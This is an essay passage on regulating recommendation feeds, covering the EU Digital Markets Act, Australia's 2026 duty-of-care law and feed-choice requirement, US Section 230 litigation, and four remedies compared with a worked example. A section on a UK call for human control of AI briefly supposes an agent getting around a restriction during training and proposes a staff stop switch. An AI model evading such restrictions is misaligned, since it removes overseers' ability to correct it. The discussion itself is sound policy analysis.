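A second EU law, the Digital Markets Act, covers gatekeepers, the companies that the Commission designates because businesses depend on them to reach customers. *Recommendation Power* (Franck and Peitz, 2026) examines how far the Act limits what these companies recommend. It defines recommendation power as the overlap of two kinds of control. Information power comes from selecting and ordering the options that users see. Intermediation power comes from standing between users and the businesses that need to reach them. A video platform with most of a creator's audience has both, while a newspaper critic who ranks restaurants has some information power but little intermediation power, because the restaurants can find customers without the critic.

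Franck and Peitz use independent advice as the benchmark for recommendations and distinguish fifteen other objectives that could lead a platform away from it. Some bring in money at once, such as selling places in the recommendation list or promoting the platform's own products. Others pay off later, such as keeping users engaged or making them dependent on the company's other services. A further group includes ideological influence, users' welfare and safety.

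They conclude that the Digital Markets Act constrains the design of recommenders but does not regulate recommendation power as such. The clearest constraint is Article 6(5), which forbids a gatekeeper to rank its own products and services above similar ones from other companies. Suppose the company in the example ran its own film studio and became a gatekeeper. Article 6(5) would stop it from ranking the studio's cooking lessons above similar lessons by independent creators, but would still let it rank every rant above every lesson because rants held viewers for longer.

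The act also imposes data and transparency duties and prohibits circumvention. For example, a gatekeeper could not give people a free choice of service and then use its recommendations to undermine that choice. These provisions protect some user choices and some businesses' access to users, but they do not give either group a say in the overall ranking objective.

Even a regulator with wider powers would find it hard to identify the objective behind a ranking. Franck and Peitz note that outsiders can observe design features but not the objectives behind them. If a feed promotes angry clips, the company may want engagement, advertising revenue or political influence, and the ranking can look the same in each case. Businesses and users often cannot tell whether a prominent position reflects relevance, payment or favouritism. Competition authorities are used to judging particular acts, such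 as a refusal to supply a rival, but a platform adjusts its ranking continually.

Some critics fear that the act already gives the Commission too much control. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), an American research centre, objects that the Commission judges whether consent is sufficiently "free" and interfaces sufficiently "neutral" under indeterminate standards. It argues that the act provides no way to tell when markets are fair enough, so there is no obvious point at which the Commission should stop. Under such a standard, a company can be fined without being told what would comply. The objection is weaker against Article 6(5), where an investigator can compare the treatment of two similar products, than against a general duty to recommend neutrally, since any ranking has to put something first.

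### Australia's choice of feeds

On 8 September 2026 the Australian government published a draft law that would make online companies responsible for preventing foreseeable harm. In *My feed, My Way* (2026), Prime Minister Albanese promised that social media platforms would have to ask new and existing users whether they wanted their default feed to show personalised recommendations or only the friends and creators they had chosen to follow. He described the plan as "not about giving government control, it is about giving people control."

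The draft gave most of the new powers to the government. Under the Australian Government's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), the minister "may" require platforms to provide user empowerment tools, such as control over the kind of content recommended to users. The duty did not include a right for users to choose their feeds. The minister could also add kinds of harm and design features to the law's lists, but first had to seek advice from the eSafety Commissioner, the country's online safety regulator. The draft did not list the minister's choice of user empowerment tools among the decisions that required this advice.

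The draft gave the commissioner an unusually direct way to correct companies. A commissioner who reasonably believed that a company was failing in its duty could order it to take specified action to prevent another failure. In the invented feed, the commissioner might order the engineers to stop recommending a dangerous stunt. Companies would have to assess their risks in writing at least once a year and before any change that could add to them. They would also have to record how effective they expected their remedies to be and keep each assessment for six years. The commissioner could demand a copy within 30 days.

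However, the duty required a safe online environment only "so far as is reasonably practicable", which meant weighing the likelihood and severity of harm against the cost and the effect on privacy. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) called the protections narrow and contrasted them with the Digital Services Act, in which risks to democracy, elections, media freedom and fundamental rights are central. A regulator can order corrections only for harms that the law covers, so an Australian order to protect children from a stunt would have been easier to justify than one to protect an election.

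The opposition worried instead that the draft left too much power with the minister and contained inadequate safeguards for free speech and journalism, according to the Liberal Party's *Coalition opposes Labor’s digital duty of care bill it’s current form*. In October the minister, Anika Wells, reduced those powers in a revised bill, according to The Queenslander's *Social media bill revamp snatches minister’s powers* (2026). The House of Representatives also amended the bill, and the Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee's November report, *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), covers those amendments.

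Parliament passed the law on 25 November. Smalley (2026) reports in *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms* that it requires companies to produce annual written risk assessments and identify major design changes that create new harms. According to Channel 4 News' *Should social media algorithms be opt-in?* (2026), platforms will have to notify users and let them choose a following-only or an algorithmic feed as their default. The possible penalties also grew after September, when the government announced a maximum of A$109.2 million. ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law* (2026) reports that the law exposes technology companies to multibillion-dollar fines.

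| Matter | Draft of 8 September | Law as reported in November |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of feeds | Promised by the government; the minister could require it | Platforms must notify users and offer the choice |
| Risk assessment | In writing, at least yearly and before risky changes | In writing, yearly, and identifying major design changes that create new harms |
| Greatest penalty | A$109.2 million | Billions of dollars |

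Most people keep the default, as most participants in the X experiment had, so it matters that everybody is asked to choose. Teach Us Consent, the group whose campaign preceded the Australian plan, had asked for recommendations to be off unless a user turned them on, and it regards the compulsory question as consistent with that aim. How platforms word the question and arrange the buttons could still influence the answers.

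Angus, Burgess and Third (2026), in *Australia Wants an Off Switch for 'The Algorithm.' That's the Wrong Fix*, support the duty of care but criticise how the government presented it. They point out that nobody can switch off "the algorithm", because platforms use many algorithms to detect spam, remove harmful posts, place advertisements and sort search results. Even a chronological feed follows rules about what to include and in what order. They think the important questions are what the system optimises and whose interests it serves, and users don't decide either of these by choosing between two feeds designed by the platform.

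The draft's wording illustrates their first point. The draft defined a recommender feature as one that selects material using any information associated with a user's account and displays it to that user. Read literally, this includes the promised alternative to a recommender, a feed of followed accounts, because the list of accounts a user follows is also information associated with her account.

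Angus and colleagues also argue that removing recommendations can remove protection. YouTube worked with outside experts on recommendations for children and teenagers. Its system spreads out videos that may be harmless individually but harmful in large numbers, such as make-up videos. A purely chronological feed could not do this. Australia's ban on social media accounts for under-16s, in force since December 2025, has taken accounts with these protections away from younger teenagers.

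The criticism is right that an off switch does not give users control over the algorithm, but it somewhat undervalues the switch. The YouTube safeguards depend on the company's choice to consult experts, which it could reverse. A right to refuse personalised recommendations would help users even if a company never consulted anyone. This right is a veto, and it is misleading only when politicians describe it as control over the algorithm. Angus and colleagues would prefer feeds that let people nominate sources they value or adjust the ranking objectives, and they mention Bluesky, where users can design and share feeds. Those options would let a viewer steer part of her feed, though they would take more of her time than a single choice.

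### Liability for recommendations in the United States

American law on recommendations has developed largely through lawsuits over harm that has already happened. The main obstacle for claimants is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information provided by someone else. If a user posts a lie, the person it harms can sue the user but usually not the platform. Courts disagree about whether the platform keeps this protection when its own software recommends the post.

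The Supreme Court decided *Gonzalez v. Google* in 2023 without settling whether Section 230 protects a platform's recommendations, and two federal appeals courts have since disagreed. In August 2024 the Third Circuit ruled against TikTok in a case about a ten-year-old girl who died after trying a choking "challenge". Her mother alleged that TikTok had recommended a video of it to her. The court held that the recommendation was TikTok's own speech, so Section 230 did not protect it. In February 2025 the Fourth Circuit ruled for Meta in a case brought by the daughter of one of the nine people murdered at a Charleston church in 2015. She alleged that Facebook's ranking had helped to radicalise the killer. The court treated arranging other people's posts as part of publishing, which Section 230 protects.

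The outcome of a lawsuit can therefore depend on where the claimant sues and what she complains about. Some claimants challenge the design of the service, including features such as endless scrolling, rather than particular posts. In March 2026 a jury in Los Angeles found Meta and YouTube negligent in such a case, brought by a young woman who said she had become addicted to their services as a child.

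Supporters of wider liability argue that recommending a post may be unlawful even if the post itself is lawful. If a company designs a recommender to maximise engagement and knows that it may push vulnerable people towards self-harm, they think the company should be liable for the harm, as the maker of a dangerous product would be. Their argument fits the way control is divided in a feed, because the author of a post controls its words but only the company decides how its recommender scores the post for a stranger.

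In Techdirt's *Yes, Section 230 Should Apply Equally To Algorithmic Recommendations* (2026), Mike Masnick argues against removing Section 230 protection from recommendations. He says its main benefit is that it lets courts dismiss weak cases early and cheaply. Without it, he argues, platforms would still win, because a recommendation is an opinion and the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects opinions, including those a company expresses through software. But small sites and individuals, unlike large companies, could not afford to fight a case long enough to win, so removing the protection would hurt the platforms with the least power.

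Masnick's argument about cost is strong, and it would hold even if some claimants deserved to win. His argument about opinion is weaker. A critic who recommends a film thinks it is worth seeing, but a ranking model may put a video first because it predicts that a viewer will keep watching. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's selection of posts under its own standards as expression, but left open how to treat a feed that responds only to users' behaviour. One jury cannot settle a constitutional question, but the Los Angeles verdict also counts against the prediction that every such case must fail.

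Liability gives injured people influence over a company's choices, because managers who expect to pay damages have a reason to be careful. But it gives injured people little control over the feed, since a judgment usually comes years after the harm and the company can pay it without changing the ranking. Managers may also overreact. A site that cannot afford to defend its recommendations of posts about suicide may stop recommending any of them, including those that help people find support.

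### A call for humans to keep control

On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham, the UK prime minister, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that AI could soon improve itself without human direction. Britain will hold the presidency in 2027 and plans to seek a "Manchester Compact" at the G20. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

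The call for human control does not specify which humans should have it. On a loose reading, a feed run by company executives to maximise hours watched already satisfies the principle, because executives are human, even if the feed keeps children awake. A strict reading would require everyone affected to share control, which would rule out nearly every company and many governments. This uncertainty matters more for a powerful AI system that improves itself. Six directors might be able to steer it perfectly while everyone else had no say in what it did.

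"Control" is just as open to interpretation. If it means a veto, a working off switch would be enough, at least while people could still tolerate the consequences of using it. If it means steering, people also need a target, a way to measure results against it and a means of correction. Disclosure and independent checks would help with measurement. Oversight could mean the power to correct or only the power to veto. "Beneficial use" suggests a target, but governments would have to agree on whose benefit counts.

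The word "always" raises the question of when humans must exercise control, on which writers about weapons disagree. In the crash of May 2010, the exchange's software paused trading for five seconds without human approval. That pause was acceptable if humans can keep control by writing rules in advance, but not if they must decide each case as it arises. Allowing control through advance rules also permits a great deal of other automation. It is still the more sensible reading for systems that act faster than people can, provided that somebody later checks whether the rule worked and can change it.

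Governments could make the principle testable by naming, for each important kind of decision, who may make it, what they must measure and how quickly they must be able to act. For AI research, a compact might require that a company's staff can stop a training run within an hour if an agent gets around a restriction, and that outside inspectors regularly test the alarm. This would give particular people a veto over a particular risk, but it would not give citizens control over the direction of AI research. That would require a further decision about who sets the direction.

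Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British bill on AI, so the call creates no new legal duty for now. Teach Us Consent is asking Britain to adopt the same kind of choice over recommendations as Australia. Channel 4 News reported that a government spokesperson responded that Britain was introducing a ban on social media for under-16s. A ban lets the state refuse the service on behalf of one age group, but it doesn't change how much influence adults have over their feeds.

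### Four remedies for one feed

Governments mainly have four ways to change who controls a recommender. They can give users choices, impose duties on the platform, require outside audits, or limit the platform's size or reach.

| Remedy | Who gains power | What they can change | What they still cannot do |
|---|---|---|---|
| User choice | Each user who takes it up | Her own list, or at least whether the platform personalises it | Change what other people see, or the ranking objective |
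| Duties on the platform | A regulator, working through the company's engineers | Results that the law covers and somebody can measure | Judge success without reliable data |
| Outside audit | Auditors and researchers | What the public and regulators know | Order a change |
| Limits on size or reach | Rival companies, or nobody in particular | How much one company or post can affect | Choose what people see instead |

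Suppose that 20% of the videos the invented feed recommends to teenagers are hostile political rants, and that a government wants to halve this share. Among teenagers who switch to a following-only feed, the share falls to 5%. If 30% of them switch, the average drops to 15.5% (0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 5). Two-thirds would have to switch for the average to reach 10%. The option to switch works well for teenagers who want it, but the government cannot use it to reach a target average, because it does not decide how many will switch, and those who most enjoy the rants are the least likely to.

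A duty on the platform can reach the target more directly. The regulator sets a limit of 10%, and the engineers reduce the weight on sharing. If the share of political rants drops only to 14%, they reduce the weight again or try something else until it is low enough. Of the four remedies, only this one combines a target, a measurement and a means of correction. It also creates the greatest danger of abuse, because a government that can limit political rants can limit criticism of itself, as the Australian opposition feared of its government's draft. A target that does not depend on viewpoint, such as the share of teenagers using the app after midnight, would carry less of this risk.

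The measurement can also be wrong. The company may report a share of 9% because its software now classifies many rants as comedy. An auditor could draw a random sample of 1,000 recommendations and ask people to watch them. If 160 are rants, the estimate is 16%, with a margin of error of about 2.3 percentage points, so chance cannot explain the difference. But the auditor cannot correct the problem. Under Article 37 of the Digital Services Act, very large platforms must pay for an independent audit every year, but they choose the auditor and can reject the auditor's recommendations if they explain why. Audits are therefore most useful when a regulator can act on the findings.

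Limits on a company's size, by contrast, do not directly change its formula. If the government splits the company into two and both successors keep the same formula, rants will still make up 20% of what teenagers see. Competition may lower that share if viewers can easily leave, but the companies may also compete for viewing time by promoting more rants. Arun argues in *Restricting Platform Creep* that antitrust law can curb one firm's power but cannot address practices common to the whole industry, or the political influence of its largest companies. Arun argues that platform regulation can restrict those practices but not that influence. Companies could use their influence to weaken the duties that a regulator is supposed to enforce.

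Limits on reach are more like the trading pause, since nobody has to identify the harmful item first. In 2019 WhatsApp limited the forwarding of any message to five chats at a time. In April 2020 it lowered the limit to one chat for messages that had already been forwarded many times, and soon reported that such messages had fallen by 70%. The rule slowed both false rumours and useful warnings. If a government imposed a similar limit on the invented feed, fact-checkers and viewers would have more time to respond before a video reached millions of people, and the government would not have to decide which videos people should see.
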